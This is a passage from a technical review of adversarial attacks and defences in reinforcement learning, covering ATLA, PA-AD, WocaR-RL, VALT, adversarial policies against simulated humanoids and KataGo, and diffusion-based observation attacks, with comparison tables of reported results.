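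The tiny budgets are a much better argument, because changes that small don't hide any information about the game. Together with the success of smoothing in Pong, they make the claim likely for the attacks that researchers usually run on Atari. With a much larger budget, the decision rule would matter more.

Li and colleagues go further and infer that a robust agent need not give up any natural reward, since in their theory the ordinary optimal policy is already the robust one. Most of the smoothed Atari agents came close to this. On the robots, the combined agents still lost between 16% (Walker2d) and 46% (Hopper) of their natural reward under the strongest attack. The theory assumes an optimal agent and a finite set of actions, so these losses do not refute it.

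## Stronger adversaries and cheaper training since ATLA

An ATLA agent trains against a single adversary, which learns by trying random changes to the readings and repeating the ones that did harm. An attacker with a more efficient search might find weaknesses that this training never exposed. ATLA also needs more experience than ordinary training, so it is only worth using if defences that need less protect less well. Researchers have studied both issues since 2021, with conflicting results.

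### Why ATLA's adversary fails on images

ATLA's adversary chooses a separate change for every number in the observation, which is 11 numbers per step for a Hopper agent and 28,224 for a typical Atari agent. The adversary receives a single reward after each step, which doesn't show which of the changes harmed the agent. Random changes to so many pixels also mostly cancel out, so early in training hardly anything the adversary tries affects the agent, and the adversary has almost nothing to learn from.

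*Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* reports this failure on ordinary Atari agents. It refers to ATLA's type of adversary as SA-RL and compares it with a new attack, PA-AD (policy adversarial actor director), which trained for the same number of steps. These are the average scores of DQN agents over 1,000 episodes:

| Game | Budget per pixel | No attack | Random noise | Gradient-sign attack | SA-RL | PA-AD |
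|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 0.0002 | 21 | 21 | −10 | 20 | −21 |
| Freeway | 0.0003 | 34 | 34 | 12 | 34 | 9 |
| RoadRunner | 0.0005 | 46,278 | 44,725 | 17,012 | 43,615 | 0 |
| Boxing | 0.001 | 96 | 95 | 53 | 94 | 19 |

SA-RL did little more damage than random noise. PA-AD did the most damage of any attack in all 13 combinations of game and training algorithm. In Pong it made the agent lose every point with a budget of about a twentieth of one brightness step. The comparison shows that SA-RL learns slowly from images, though it might still succeed with far more training.

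### PA-AD: choosing an action instead of an image

A false observation can harm an agent only through the action it causes, so PA-AD splits the attack into two parts. A learned network, the *director*, outputs a target change in the agent's behaviour. A search procedure, the *actor*, then looks for a permitted observation that produces it.

For an agent that draws its actions at random, the director outputs a direction d with one number per action. The numbers sum to zero, because any probability that one action loses must go to the others. The actor then solves

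maximise ‖π(·|ŝ) − π(·|s)‖ over ŝ in B(s), with π(·|ŝ) − π(·|s) pointing in the direction d

Suppose an agent chooses among three actions with probabilities of 70%, 20% and 10%, and the director outputs (−1, 0, 1). The actor searches for the observation that moves as much probability as possible from the first action to the third. If the budget allows a shift of 25 percentage points, the agent samples its action with probabilities of 45%, 20% and 35%. The director then learns from the negative of the agent's reward, as ATLA's adversary does.

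The director never has to decide how far to push. Write Q̃(s,a) for the agent's action value when the optimal adversary attacks at every later step. An agent that sees ŝ in state s can then expect

Σₐ π(a|ŝ) Q̃(s,a)

which is a weighted sum of the probabilities. If moving 10 points of probability from one action to another costs the agent some reward, moving 25 points costs it two and a half times as much. Theorem 4 of the paper makes this precise by proving that some optimal adversary always pushes the policy as far as the budget allows in its chosen direction.

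A DQN agent always takes its highest-scoring action, so the director simply names an action and the actor tries to make it score highest. For robots, the director names a set of torques, and the actor looks for the observation that brings the agent's torques closest to them. This leaves the director with far fewer choices than SA-RL has:

| Task | Numbers SA-RL must choose per step | What PA-AD's director must choose |
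|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 11 | 3 torques |
| Walker2d, HalfCheetah | 17 | 6 torques |
| Ant | 111 | 8 torques |
| Atari | 28,224 | 1 of at most 18 actions |

For problems with finitely many states and actions, the best director combined with a perfect actor is an optimal adversary (Theorem 7). In practice, the actor's gradient steps may miss the best observation, and the director network may learn a poor strategy.

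PA-AD's actor needs the gradients of the agent's network, whereas ATLA's adversary needed only black-box access. The requirement does not limit developers training or testing an agent, since they already have the weights. An outsider would have to run the actor on a substitute network, an option that *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* mentions but does not test.

PA-AD usually cut the reward of ordinary PPO agents further than SA-RL had in 2021. It reduced the Hopper agent's reward to 160 (636 under SA-RL), the Walker2d agent's to 804 (1,086) and the Ant agent's to −2,580 (−872). It was not optimal on HalfCheetah, where SA-RL reduced the reward to −660 and PA-AD to −356.

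### ATLA agents under PA-AD

*Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* also describes PA-ATLA, which trains the agent in alternation with PA-AD instead of SA-RL. The comparison uses the strongest ATLA agents from 2021, those with memory and smoothing. Each cell gives the average reward over 50 episodes under SA-RL, followed by the reward under PA-AD:

| Robot | SA-PPO | ATLA | PA-ATLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 1,076 / 856 | 1,772 / 1,232 | 1,529 / 2,521 |
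| Walker2d | 2,908 / 1,042 | 3,663 / 1,224 | 3,450 / 2,248 |
| HalfCheetah | 3,028 / 2,512 | 5,058 / 2,576 | 4,872 / 3,840 |
| Ant | 2,511 / −1,296 | 3,765 / 220 | 3,694 / 2,986 |

Much of ATLA's protection disappeared. On Ant, the agent that had kept a reward of 3,765 under every attack in 2021 fell to 220. The smoothed agent did even worse there, which also weakens the 2021 evidence that smoothing provides most of the protection when there are many readings.

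Each training method protected best against its own adversary. Under the SA-RL attack, ATLA agents outscored PA-ATLA agents by 71 points on Ant to 243 on Hopper. Each lead is only about two standard errors, but ATLA was ahead on all four robots. Under the PA-AD attack, PA-ATLA agents scored higher by 1,024 to 2,766 points.

The PA-ATLA agent for Hopper specialised against PA-AD, the adversary it had trained with. It earned 2,521 under PA-AD but 1,529 under SA-RL, which uses no gradients and did less damage than PA-AD to the other two Hopper agents. A developer who tested this agent only with PA-AD would have overestimated its robustness by about 1,000 points.

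The paper ranks agents by their average reward across five attacks, which gives random noise the same weight as PA-AD. Each agent's lowest reward across the attacks is more informative. PA-ATLA also leads on that measure, most narrowly on Hopper, where its lowest reward was 1,529 and ATLA's was 1,232.

### Estimating the worst case without an adversary

Training any adversary requires running the agent under attack and recording what happens. *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking* (Liang, Sun and colleagues, 2022) introduces worst-case-aware robust reinforcement learning (WocaR-RL), which avoids this. It trains a second critic, a network that estimates Q̃(s,a), the action value under the worst possible attack.

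Let A(s) be the set of actions that some permitted false observation can make the agent take in state s. The critic learns to satisfy

Q̃(s,a) = E[ r + γ min over a′ in A(s′) of Q̃(s′,a′) ]

For example, suppose a robot near a ledge earns a reward of 1 for its current step. In the next state, an attacker can make it go straight, which is worth 60, or turn towards the ledge, which is worth 20. At γ = 0.99, the current action is worth 1 + 0.99 × 20 = 20.8. A steadier network that the attacker could not trick into turning would raise this to 60.4. A better decision rule would also raise it, but by less. If the robot walked further from the ledge, so that a wrong turn was still worth 50, the value would be 50.5. The method can therefore reward improvements to either the network or the decision rule.

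The critic can learn from the agent's ordinary experience. False observations do not change how the environment responds to an action, so a record of a true state, an action, a reward and the next state is equally valid whether or not anyone was attacking. The formula accounts for the attacker by using the worst action in A(s′).

Convex relaxation supplies the set A(s′). The set may include actions that no attacker could cause, so if the critic is accurate, the estimate can be too pessimistic but never too optimistic. The critic is a trained network, so its estimate is not certified. During training on Walker2d and Ant, the estimate rose and fell roughly in line with the reward under the PA-AD attack.

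WocaR-PPO adds the critic's estimate, multiplied by a weight, to the advantage of each action. The weight rises from zero during training, to 0.8 on most of the robots and 0.5 on Ant, so the agent first learns to move and then to be careful. The method also uses the smoothness penalty from SA-PPO, but applies it more strongly in states where a mistake is costly. A general measure of this is the gap between the best and worst action values,

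w(s) = maxₐ Q(s,a) − minₐ Q(s,a)

In Pong, the gap is large when the ball is close to the agent's paddle and small when the choice of move makes little difference. SA-PPO penalises sharp changes in the policy equally in both situations.

Liang and colleagues compared five defences under random noise, the maximal action difference attack, Robust Sarsa, SA-RL and PA-AD. For each of the last two, they trained 100 adversaries against every agent and kept the strongest. The cells give the natural reward followed by the lowest reward under any attack. RADIAL-PPO is the version of Oikarinen and colleagues' adversarial loss for PPO:

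| Defence | Hopper | Walker2d | HalfCheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SA-PPO | 3,705 → 856 | 4,487 → 1,042 | 3,632 → 2,512 | 4,292 → −1,296 |
| RADIAL-PPO | 3,740 → 1,439 | 5,251 → 1,395 | 4,724 → 2,674 | 5,076 → 1,544 |
| ATLA | 3,291 → 1,232 | 3,842 → 1,224 | 6,157 → 2,576 | 5,359 → 220 |
| PA-ATLA | 3,449 → 1,529 | 4,178 → 2,248 | 6,289 → 3,840 | 5,469 → 2,986 |
| WocaR-PPO | 3,616 → 2,390 | 4,156 → 2,722 | 6,032 → 4,269 | 5,596 → 3,164 |

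WocaR-PPO kept the most reward under attack on every robot, and its natural reward was little or no lower than ATLA's. On Walker2d it learned to walk with a lowered body, while the PA-ATLA agent hopped on one leg. Liang and colleagues suspect that the hopping agent had specialised against a particular attacker. The lowered walk is easier to explain as general caution, since it makes a fall less likely whatever the cause.

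The comparison is less independent than it looks. The same four researchers developed PA-AD and WocaR-RL, and they describe the ATLA and PA-ATLA results as reproductions, but every average is identical to the one in their earlier paper, while several standard deviations differ. For the PA-ATLA agent on Ant under PA-AD, both papers give an average of 2,986, but the standard deviation is 864 in the earlier paper and 364 in the later one. WocaR-PPO leads that agent by 178, which is 1.4 standard errors with the larger standard deviation and 3.2 with the smaller, so whether the lead could easily be chance depends on which figure is used.

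WocaR-RL also works on images. Liang and colleagues applied it to DQN and attacked with ten gradient steps, with the gradient-sign attack and with PA-AD. At a budget of 3/255, the lowest scores were:

| Game | Ordinary DQN | SA-DQN | RADIAL-DQN | WocaR-DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | −21 | 18.7 | 13.2 | 19.7 |
| Freeway | 0 | 9.5 | 10.8 | 12.3 |
| BankHeist | 0 | 489 | 508 | 754 |
| RoadRunner | 0 | 4,214 | 1,290 | 8,239 |

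WocaR-DQN came first in all four games, but in RoadRunner it still lost more than 80% of its natural score of 44,156. At the more usual budget of 1/255, it scored 38,954 under PA-AD, about the same as SA-DQN's 38,432. These defences therefore differ mostly at larger budgets than the smoothed agents of 2020 faced.

PA-AD cut SA-DQN's Freeway score from 30.0 to 20.1 at a budget of 1/255. This is hard to reconcile with the 2020 work of Zhang and colleagues, who certified every action of such an agent in their test games. A correct certificate rules out that loss, so the two groups must have tested different agents or games with different frames.

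ATLA has no DQN version in these tests, because alternating training takes a lot of computation with images. Liang and colleagues did test PA-ATLA on BankHeist with A2C, which is closely related to A3C. At 3/255 the PA-ATLA agent's lowest score was 757, compared with 644 for a smoothed agent and 879 for WocaR-RL. PA-ATLA can therefore protect an agent that takes images as input, at least in this game.

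### What the training costs

Liang and colleagues trained all five defences on the same model of graphics card, a GeForce GTX 1080 Ti:

| Defence | Hopper: hours | Hopper: million steps | Ant: hours | Ant: million steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SA-PPO | 3.0 | 2.0 | 8.9 | 10.0 |
| RADIAL-PPO | 3.2 | 4.0 | 10.2 | 10.0 |
| ATLA | 5.6 | 5.0 | 12.8 | 10.0 |
| PA-ATLA | 5.2 | 5.0 | 12.3 | 10.0 |
| WocaR-PPO | 2.3 | 2.0 | 8.7 | 7.5 |

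ATLA took 2.4 times as long to train as WocaR-PPO on Hopper and 1.5 times as long on Ant. PA-ATLA was only slightly faster than ATLA. Its director has less to learn, but its actor runs a gradient search at every step.

The step counts for ATLA are in dispute. Nakanishi and colleagues count 10 million steps for Hopper and 20 million for Ant, twice the figures above, because the agent and the adversary each need their own experience. By their count, ATLA used five times as many steps as WocaR-PPO on Hopper and twice as many on Ant, where they trained WocaR-PPO for 10 million steps. Training hours are the safer comparison because they don't depend on how steps are counted.

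When Liang and colleagues stopped every method at WocaR-PPO's number of steps, ATLA agents mostly became less robust. Their lowest reward fell from 2,576 to 1,856 on HalfCheetah and from 220 to −349 on Ant. On Walker2d, however, the agent with less training earned more under PA-AD (1,544) than the fully trained one (1,224), although the extra training had raised the reward under SA-RL from 2,092 to 3,663. With one agent in each case, this may be luck, but it would also happen if ATLA agents gradually specialised in the kind of adversary they trained against.

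The number of training steps matters more for a real robot than for a simulated one, where a few extra hours on one graphics card make little difference. On Hopper, 5 million steps would take 11 hours of hopping, and WocaR-PPO's 2 million steps would take less than half that.

### Virtual Alternative Training

PPO goes through each batch of experience several times and then discards it. *Off-policy* algorithms such as soft actor-critic (SAC) keep old experience for reuse, so they need far fewer steps. ATLA does not combine well with them because its adversary learns how one fixed agent responds to false observations, and old experience becomes inaccurate once the agent has changed.

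Nakanishi and colleagues remove the adversary's separate learning process in a method called Virtual Alternative Training (VALT). The adversary wants exactly what the agent wants to avoid, so its value function is the agent's with the sign reversed. If the agent already has a good estimate of Q(s,a) under attack, the value to the adversary of reporting ŝ in state s is

−Σₐ π(a|ŝ) Q(s,a)

The adversary can therefore choose its false observations by consulting the agent's own critic.

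VALT also makes the adversary less extreme. Instead of always reporting the worst observation, it draws one with probability

ν(ŝ|s) ∝ p(ŝ|s) exp(−V(s,ŝ)/α)

Here p is the uniform distribution over B(s), and V(s,ŝ) is the agent's value in state s when the adversary reports ŝ. Suppose the adversary has only two possible reports, which give the agent values of 90 and 100. At α = 10 it picks the report that is worse for the agent 73% of the time, and at α = 1 it does so almost always. With a very large α, it picks almost at random.

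One version, VALT-SOFT, trains a network to imitate this distribution. The other, VALT-EPS, finds a bad observation using gradient steps, returns it with a fixed probability, and otherwise returns random noise.

Nakanishi and colleagues argue that the softer adversary makes training more stable, because two sides trained in strict alternation can easily miss their balance point, which can be very sharp, as in the game with reward xy. They found that SAC agents trained against a separate PPO adversary, much as in ATLA, were clearly less robust than VALT agents on HalfCheetah, Walker2d and Ant, despite using several times as many steps.

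These results come from the same study as the earlier comparison of ATLA with smoothing alone, again with adversaries trained by both PPO and SAC. The SAC agents also faced an attack that follows the gradients of their own critic. Each figure is the lowest average reward under any attack:

| Defence | Hopper | Walker2d | HalfCheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with smoothing | 1,528 | 281 | 2,839 | 3,196 |
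| ATLA | 1,806 | 2,359 | 3,504 | 2,408 |
| PA-ATLA | 1,020 | 1,625 | 3,235 | 2,700 |
| WocaR-PPO | 1,575 | 3,791 | 1,566 | −637 |
| SAC, no defence | 2,979 | 337 | −51 | −1,953 |
| SAC with smoothing | 2,947 | 5,180 | 2,026 | 68 |
| VALT-EPS | 3,212 | 3,442 | 4,647 | 1,487 |
| VALT-SOFT | 2,986 | 4,981 | 3,584 | 2,757 |

VALT-EPS has the highest figure on Hopper and HalfCheetah. On Walker2d, SAC with smoothing does best, though VALT-SOFT is within one standard error. The SAC agents needed 0.5 million steps on Hopper, 1 million on HalfCheetah, 1.5 million on Walker2d and 3 million on Ant. These are between a twentieth and a seventh of the step counts Nakanishi and colleagues give for ATLA. The reduction in computing time is probably smaller, because an off-policy algorithm trains on each step many times.

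On Hopper, an ordinary SAC agent with no defence kept 2,979 of its natural reward of 3,199 under attack, more than any PPO agent trained to be robust. SAC rewards an agent for keeping its actions random, so the agent has to learn a gait that works despite its own random torques. Nakanishi and colleagues cite a proof that this kind of training protects against some changes in physics and reward, and suggest that the protection may extend to false observations. If so, a robust way to hop existed, and much of the damage to PPO agents on Hopper came from how they were trained. Assuming that the attack budget means the same for both kinds of agent, the loss of information from false readings can't explain most of that damage. On the other three robots, ordinary SAC agents lost nearly all their reward.

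VALT's critic creates a weakness because it estimates the reward under continuing attack. A white-box attacker who follows the critic's gradient therefore takes later attacks into account, which Robust Sarsa does not. This was the most damaging attack on VALT-EPS on HalfCheetah and on both VALT agents on Ant. The PPO agents have no such critic and were not tested against this attack, so the table, if anything, understates how well VALT compares with them.

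### Attacks that leave the task learnable

An adversary that is too strong can ruin training. On Ant, VALT-SOFT agents failed to learn properly when every training observation was adversarial, and Nakanishi and colleagues found that attacking about half of the observations generally worked well. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning*, from January 2026, instead proposes varying the strength of the attack from state to state.

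The paper gives the example of a narrow bridge. Strong attacks near the bridge teach the agent to take another route if there is one. If the bridge is the only way across, the same attacks make the task impossible, and the agent learns nothing. On open ground, almost no attack causes lasting harm.

The proposal limits the attacker by what the agent could still achieve. Let Q be the best possible value of an action without an attack, and Q_worst its best possible value under the strongest attack. An attack is *α-reward-preserving* if an agent that adapted to it could still obtain at least

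Q_worst + α(Q − Q_worst)

With Q = 100, Q_worst = 20 and α = 0.6, an attack must leave a value of at least 68 achievable. The constraint ranges from allowing any attack at α = 0 to allowing no loss at α = 1.

α also determines how cautious the agent learns to be. The agent will switch to a safer option roughly when the gain in worst-case value is more than α/(1 − α) times the loss in ordinary value. If a detour loses 10 points in normal conditions, the agent will take it only if it gains more than about 15 points in the worst case at α = 0.6, or about 4.3 at α = 0.3. In a gridworld where the attacks altered the agent's movement, an agent that planned for the strongest attack stayed away from the goal, while one that planned for attacks with α = 0.3 reached it.

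Computing the best adapted policy is impossible for a robot, so the method uses a slowly updated copy of the agent instead. A gradient attack determines the direction of each perturbation. A critic estimates the return for 40 possible sizes, and the algorithm finds the largest one that preserves enough reward. It then draws the size it uses at random, mostly below that limit, so that the critic also trains on other sizes.

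The experiments fine-tuned SAC agents on HalfCheetah for 30 million steps, with three training runs per setting. Agents trained against one fixed attack size were robust mainly at that size. Training against random sizes made agents robust across a wider range, and reward-preserving training with α = 0.6 did better than random sizes at every size tested, including zero. This is good evidence that varying the attack size helps on HalfCheetah.

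It gives little evidence of how the method compares with ATLA or VALT. The main tests compare the method only with fixed and random perturbation sizes, and the attacks are computed from gradients, not by an adversary that learns to exploit the agent over an episode. The budget also limits the perturbation's Euclidean length, to 0.3 when setting the attack's strength and to at most 0.5 in training. The usual HalfCheetah budget of 0.15 for each of 17 readings allows a length of up to 0.62, which is larger if both budgets apply to readings on the same scale. The method's 30 million training steps are also 30 times what VALT needed.

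### Attacks that remember earlier attacks

SA-RL and PA-AD choose each perturbation based on the current state. *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning*, from February 2026, generates perturbations with a transformer, a network that processes sequences, so each perturbation also depends on earlier ones. The transformer uses several lengths of history at once. Short histories help it disrupt the next action, and long ones help it keep the perturbations working towards the same failure.

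The attack network learns from recorded perturbations, each with an estimate of its advantage, which is how much more harm it did than a typical perturbation in that state. The network learns to favour perturbations with a high advantage, so it can learn from the effective moments in a recording of a mostly poor attack. Once trained, it produces each perturbation in a single pass, without a gradient search.

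In the white-box form, the attacker knows the agent's weights and collects recordings by attacking it with random or gradient-based perturbations. In the black-box form, the attacker has no information about the target but can use the same environment, so it trains a substitute agent there and learns the attack on that. The substitute may use a different algorithm from the target, for example DQN in place of PPO in CartPole. The black-box form is therefore a transfer attack, whereas SA-RL is a black-box attack that is trained against the target itself.

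The paper reports that the attack reduces the agent's reward about 3% more effectively than the previous reward-based attack on Atari games, Google's football simulator and the DeepMind Control Suite, another set of simulated control tasks. This gain is small compared with PA-AD's gain over SA-RL on images. Memory should help an attacker most against agents that also have memory, such as the recurrent ones from ATLA. The 3% figure compares only attacks, so it can't be used to choose between defences.

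### Which defence has the best evidence

The evidence for VALT-EPS is strongest on HalfCheetah, where it earned a reward of 4,647 under the most damaging of eight attacks, over 1,000 more than ATLA, with a tenth of the training steps. VALT-EPS also leads on Hopper, but most of the benefit there comes from using SAC instead of PPO. On Walker2d, adding a smoothness penalty to SAC worked at least as well as either version of VALT. These results all come from one study by VALT's designers, and no other group has confirmed them in the work discussed here.

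Ant has no clear winner, because the two studies that tested the same four PPO defences ranked them in almost exactly the opposite order:

| Lowest reward on Ant | Liang and colleagues | Nakanishi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| PPO with smoothing | −1,296 | 3,196 |
| ATLA | 220 | 2,408 |
| PA-ATLA | 2,986 | 2,700 |
| WocaR-PPO | 3,164 | −637 |

The extra attacks in the later study explain only part of this. Without the adversaries trained with SAC, WocaR-PPO would still have kept only 896. The rest may come from differences in the agents' memory, differences in how each group tuned its adversaries, or variation between training runs. PA-ATLA is the only one of the four that did reasonably well in both studies, so it is the safest choice among the PPO methods on Ant, though it and ATLA used the most experience.

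The retest also changes the comparison between ATLA and PA-ATLA. ATLA did better on three robots, clearly on Hopper but by only about one standard error on Walker2d and HalfCheetah. PA-ATLA did better on Ant, which has the most readings. Choosing torques instead of readings therefore simplifies the adversary's task the most on Ant. Against ATLA agents, PA-AD was the most damaging attack only on Ant. This suggests that developers who use PPO should train against PA-AD when the observation is large, and that ATLA's simpler adversary may be good enough when it is small.

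On Atari, WocaR-DQN has the best results under PA-AD, and all of these results come from the group that designed both the defence and the attack. None of the studies tested VALT on images. The 2025 method of Li and colleagues, which reduces the maximum error in the action values, also did well on four Atari games, but its reported scores are for a gradient attack. In RoadRunner, PA-AD cut WocaR-DQN's score to 8,239, while a ten-step gradient attack with the same budget left it at 38,720, so scores under the two kinds of attack cannot be used to rank the defences.

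## Attackers who do not keep to small changes in the observation

ATLA and the defences that followed it assume an attacker who can change every reading the agent receives, but only slightly. Few real attackers are in that position. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues point out in *Adversarial Policies* (2019) that pedestrians and other drivers can affect a self-driving car's camera image only by what they do in front of it. They can't add noise to chosen pixels or make a building disappear. Similarly, a trader can place orders that appear in a rival's market data, but can't change how the rival sees anyone else's orders.

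Such an attacker cannot falsify observations, as the one in the SA-MDP can, but it has more power in another respect because no budget limits how unusual it can make the situation.

### A robot that wins lying down

Gleave and colleagues tested this kind of attack in contests between simulated humanoid robots. In *You Shall Not Pass*, a runner tries to reach a finish line and a blocker tries to stop it. In *Kick and Defend*, one robot takes a penalty kick and the other keeps goal. In *Sumo Humans*, a robot wins if it is still standing after its opponent has fallen. Each robot observes its own joints and the positions of its opponent's joints.

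Other researchers had already trained the victims for 680 million to 1.36 billion steps by self-play, in which agents learn by competing against earlier versions of their opponents. One might expect self-play to produce robust agents, because their opponents are always trying to beat them.

The attacker controls the opponent and trains a new policy for it with PPO, using a reward that depends only on who wins. The victim's weights stay fixed, so the attacker needs many practice games but no access to weights or gradients, like ATLA's adversary. Training took 20 million steps, less than 3% of the number used to train the victims, and about eight hours on four processor cores.

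The ordinary blocker in You Shall Not Pass wins 47% of its games, while the adversarial blocker wins 86% without ever standing up. It drops to the ground in a contorted position, and the runner falls over without being touched. In Sumo Humans, where falling loses the game, the adversary learned to kneel in the middle of the ring. One victim fell over in 88% of games while trying to tackle it. The adversary won only 62% and 45% of games against two other victims, less than ordinary opponents did.

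To check that the blocker wins through what the runner sees, Gleave and colleagues hid its movements. They replaced the runner's readings of its opponent with fixed values from a typical starting position and left everything else the same:

| Blocker | Wins against the normal runner | Wins against the runner that can't see it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 47% | 78% |
| Adversarial | 86% | 1% |

When the runner can't see its opponent, it does worse against an ordinary blocker but becomes almost unbeatable against the adversary. An ideal decision-maker would never do worse with more information, because it could ignore whatever didn't help, but the runner had not learned when to ignore its opponent.

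Gleave and colleagues also recorded the activations (the outputs of individual units) in the victim's policy network. They fitted a statistical model to the activations from games against an ordinary opponent, then used it to calculate how probable the activations from other games were. Activations from games against the adversary were the least probable. Unfamiliarity alone doesn't explain the victim's losses, though, because an opponent that moved at random produced activations almost as improbable but won less than 1% of games in You Shall Not Pass and in Sumo. The adversary had found unfamiliar situations that were also harmful, much as a gradient-sign attack picks out a harmful change from many of the same small size.

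The attack was much less successful when four-legged robots replaced the humanoids in the sumo ring. The attacker controlled 15 of the four-legged victim's readings, compared with 24 of the humanoid's, which fits the idea that an agent is easier to attack when the attacker controls more of its inputs. Four-legged robots may also just be harder to topple.

Retraining the runner against the adversarial blocker cut that blocker's win rate to about 10%. A runner retrained against this blocker alone lost its ability to beat the ordinary one. A runner retrained against a random mix of both kept most of its skill, although the ordinary blocker's win rate rose by about nine percentage points. Newly trained adversaries then beat both retrained runners at least as often as the first adversary had beaten the original. These new adversaries won by lying on the ground and tripping the runner. Gleave and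 colleagues see some progress in this, because the new adversaries had to obstruct the runner to win.

### Superhuman Go programs

The humanoids were not expert players, so more skill might have made them robust. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) tested this on KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo's network proposes moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a tree search explores how the game might continue. Researchers measure the search in visits, roughly the number of positions the program examines before each move. With 4,096 visits, KataGo is much stronger than the best human players.

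The adversary could only place stones or pass, like any player. It learned from games against a frozen copy of KataGo, and its tree search used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. Wang and colleagues therefore had to run the network on positions of their choice, but they did not use its weights directly.

Wang and colleagues' first adversary got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind on points. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, after training with 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo. A rule against such passes stopped it completely. The researchers then trained a new adversary against the patched program. This one gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones and captures the whole ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

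This adversary also beats KataGo without the patch:

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

Search helps, but at 10 million visits a single move takes over an hour on high-end consumer hardware.

The adversary is a poor Go player and loses to human amateurs. A Go expert on the team learned its strategy from the game records and used it to beat a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server in more than 90% of games. The expert won even after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, a very large advantage. The adversary was trained only against KataGo, but it also won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs.

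An ε-budget can't describe this attack, because the attacker does not alter KataGo's observation of the board. A policy that ignored small changes to the board would also play badly, since moving one stone can change the best move.

### Three attempts to defend Go programs

From December 2022, KataGo's developers started 0.08% of its self-play games from positions with such rings. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against KataGo, even when KataGo used only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further, and it won 47% of games against KataGo using 4,096 visits.

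Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, continued the contest. They attacked later versions of KataGo and also tried two defences of their own:

| Defence | Visits per move | New adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|
| Ring positions in training, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| Ring positions in training, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of alternating training | 65,536 | 42% |
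| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The adversaries had different amounts of training, so the table can't be used to rank the defences. More search also helped the December 2023 version. The adversary's win rate fell to 27% at 65,536 visits, according to *Beyond the Board*, an article on the website of the research group FAR.AI. But another adversary exploited a new weakness in that version, getting it to give away two stones for nothing in a situation where the rule against repeating a position prevented it from recapturing. This adversary won 91% of games at 512 visits.

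Of the three defences, alternating training is the most similar to ATLA. In each round, Tseng and colleagues trained KataGo against the latest adversary until its win rate levelled off, then trained the adversary against the improved KataGo. ATLA updates each side only once per round. To keep KataGo's general skill, they used ordinary self-play for 82% of its games. With at least 16 visits, each new version usually beat the adversary it had trained against and all earlier ones, so it didn't forget old attacks, which is a risk of alternating training.

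The training still did not prepare KataGo for new attacks. The ninth adversary, trained with a total of 26% as much computation as KataGo, won 42% of games even at 65,536 visits. Tseng and colleagues also trained a separate adversary that had never played the intermediate versions. Trained with less than 5% of KataGo's computation, it won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096, so the defence had made some attacks harder. All these adversaries used rings of slightly different shapes and sizes, which a person would find about equally easy to defend against.

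More rounds might work better, but finding new attacks took 18 times as much computation as learning to resist them. Training with ATLA has the same problem to a lesser degree, at least on robots with few readings.

KataGo uses a convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods. Its developer had suggested that such a network may learn a local way of judging groups of stones that fails on large ones. To test this, Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program of top human strength that uses a vision transformer instead. It lost to a retrained adversary, and at 512 visits it also lost 2.5% of its games to the original adversary, which had never played it before. They now suspect that self-play causes the weakness, because an opponent with the same blind spot never exploits it. The newest version of KataGo in these tests dates from May 2024, so the tests don't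 show whether later versions are more robust.

### Changing what an image shows

In *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (November 2025) return to an attacker who can rewrite the observation, but without limiting it to small changes. They argue that recent defences look strong because the usual attacks barely change what an image means. For example, changing every pixel by up to 15/255 does not move a pedestrian in a camera image. Their attack, SHIFT, replaces the image with a realistic picture of a different situation.

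SHIFT uses a diffusion model, a network that produces an image by starting from noise and removing it in stages. The attack works as follows:

1. The attacker trains the model on undisturbed play, so that it can generate a plausible next frame from the last four frames and actions.
2. During the attack, each stage also nudges the emerging frame s̃ in the direction that lowers Q(s, π(s̃)), where s is the true state. Robust Sarsa lowers the same quantity within a budget.
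3. A second network, trained to reproduce ordinary frames, makes larger errors on unnatural ones. The attack nudges the frame to reduce this error, which keeps it realistic.

One version, SHIFT-O, continues from the true history. As a car approaches a crossing, SHIFT-O might remove a pedestrian and leave the rest of the scene alone. The other version, SHIFT-I, continues from the false frames the agent has already received, so the car might seem to have passed the crossing when it hasn't.

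Sun and colleagues attacked agents in several Atari games, the shooting game Doom and the driving simulator AirSim. The table gives the lower of the average rewards under the two versions, with every frame attacked. CAR-DQN is the 2024 method that reduces the maximum error in the action values. DP-DQN and DMBP use their own diffusion models to clean up the observation before the agent acts on it.

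| Agent | Pong | Freeway | AirSim |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN, no attack | 21.0 | 34.1 | 40.3 |
| DQN | −21.0 | 1.2 | 6.2 |
| SA-DQN | −21.0 | 19.4 | 3.7 |
| WocaR-DQN | −21.0 | 20.2 | 5.1 |
| CAR-DQN | −21.0 | 10.2 | 0.6 |
| DP-DQN | −21.0 | 10.6 | 4.8 |
| DMBP | −20.6 | 19.2 | 6.2 |

The defences built for small budgets did not help in Pong. SA-DQN lost every point, although it had won every point in the small-budget tests of 2020. In AirSim, agents with the three small-budget defences scored lower under attack than the ordinary agent. However, the table gives the natural reward only for the ordinary agent, so the defended agents may already have driven worse before the attack.

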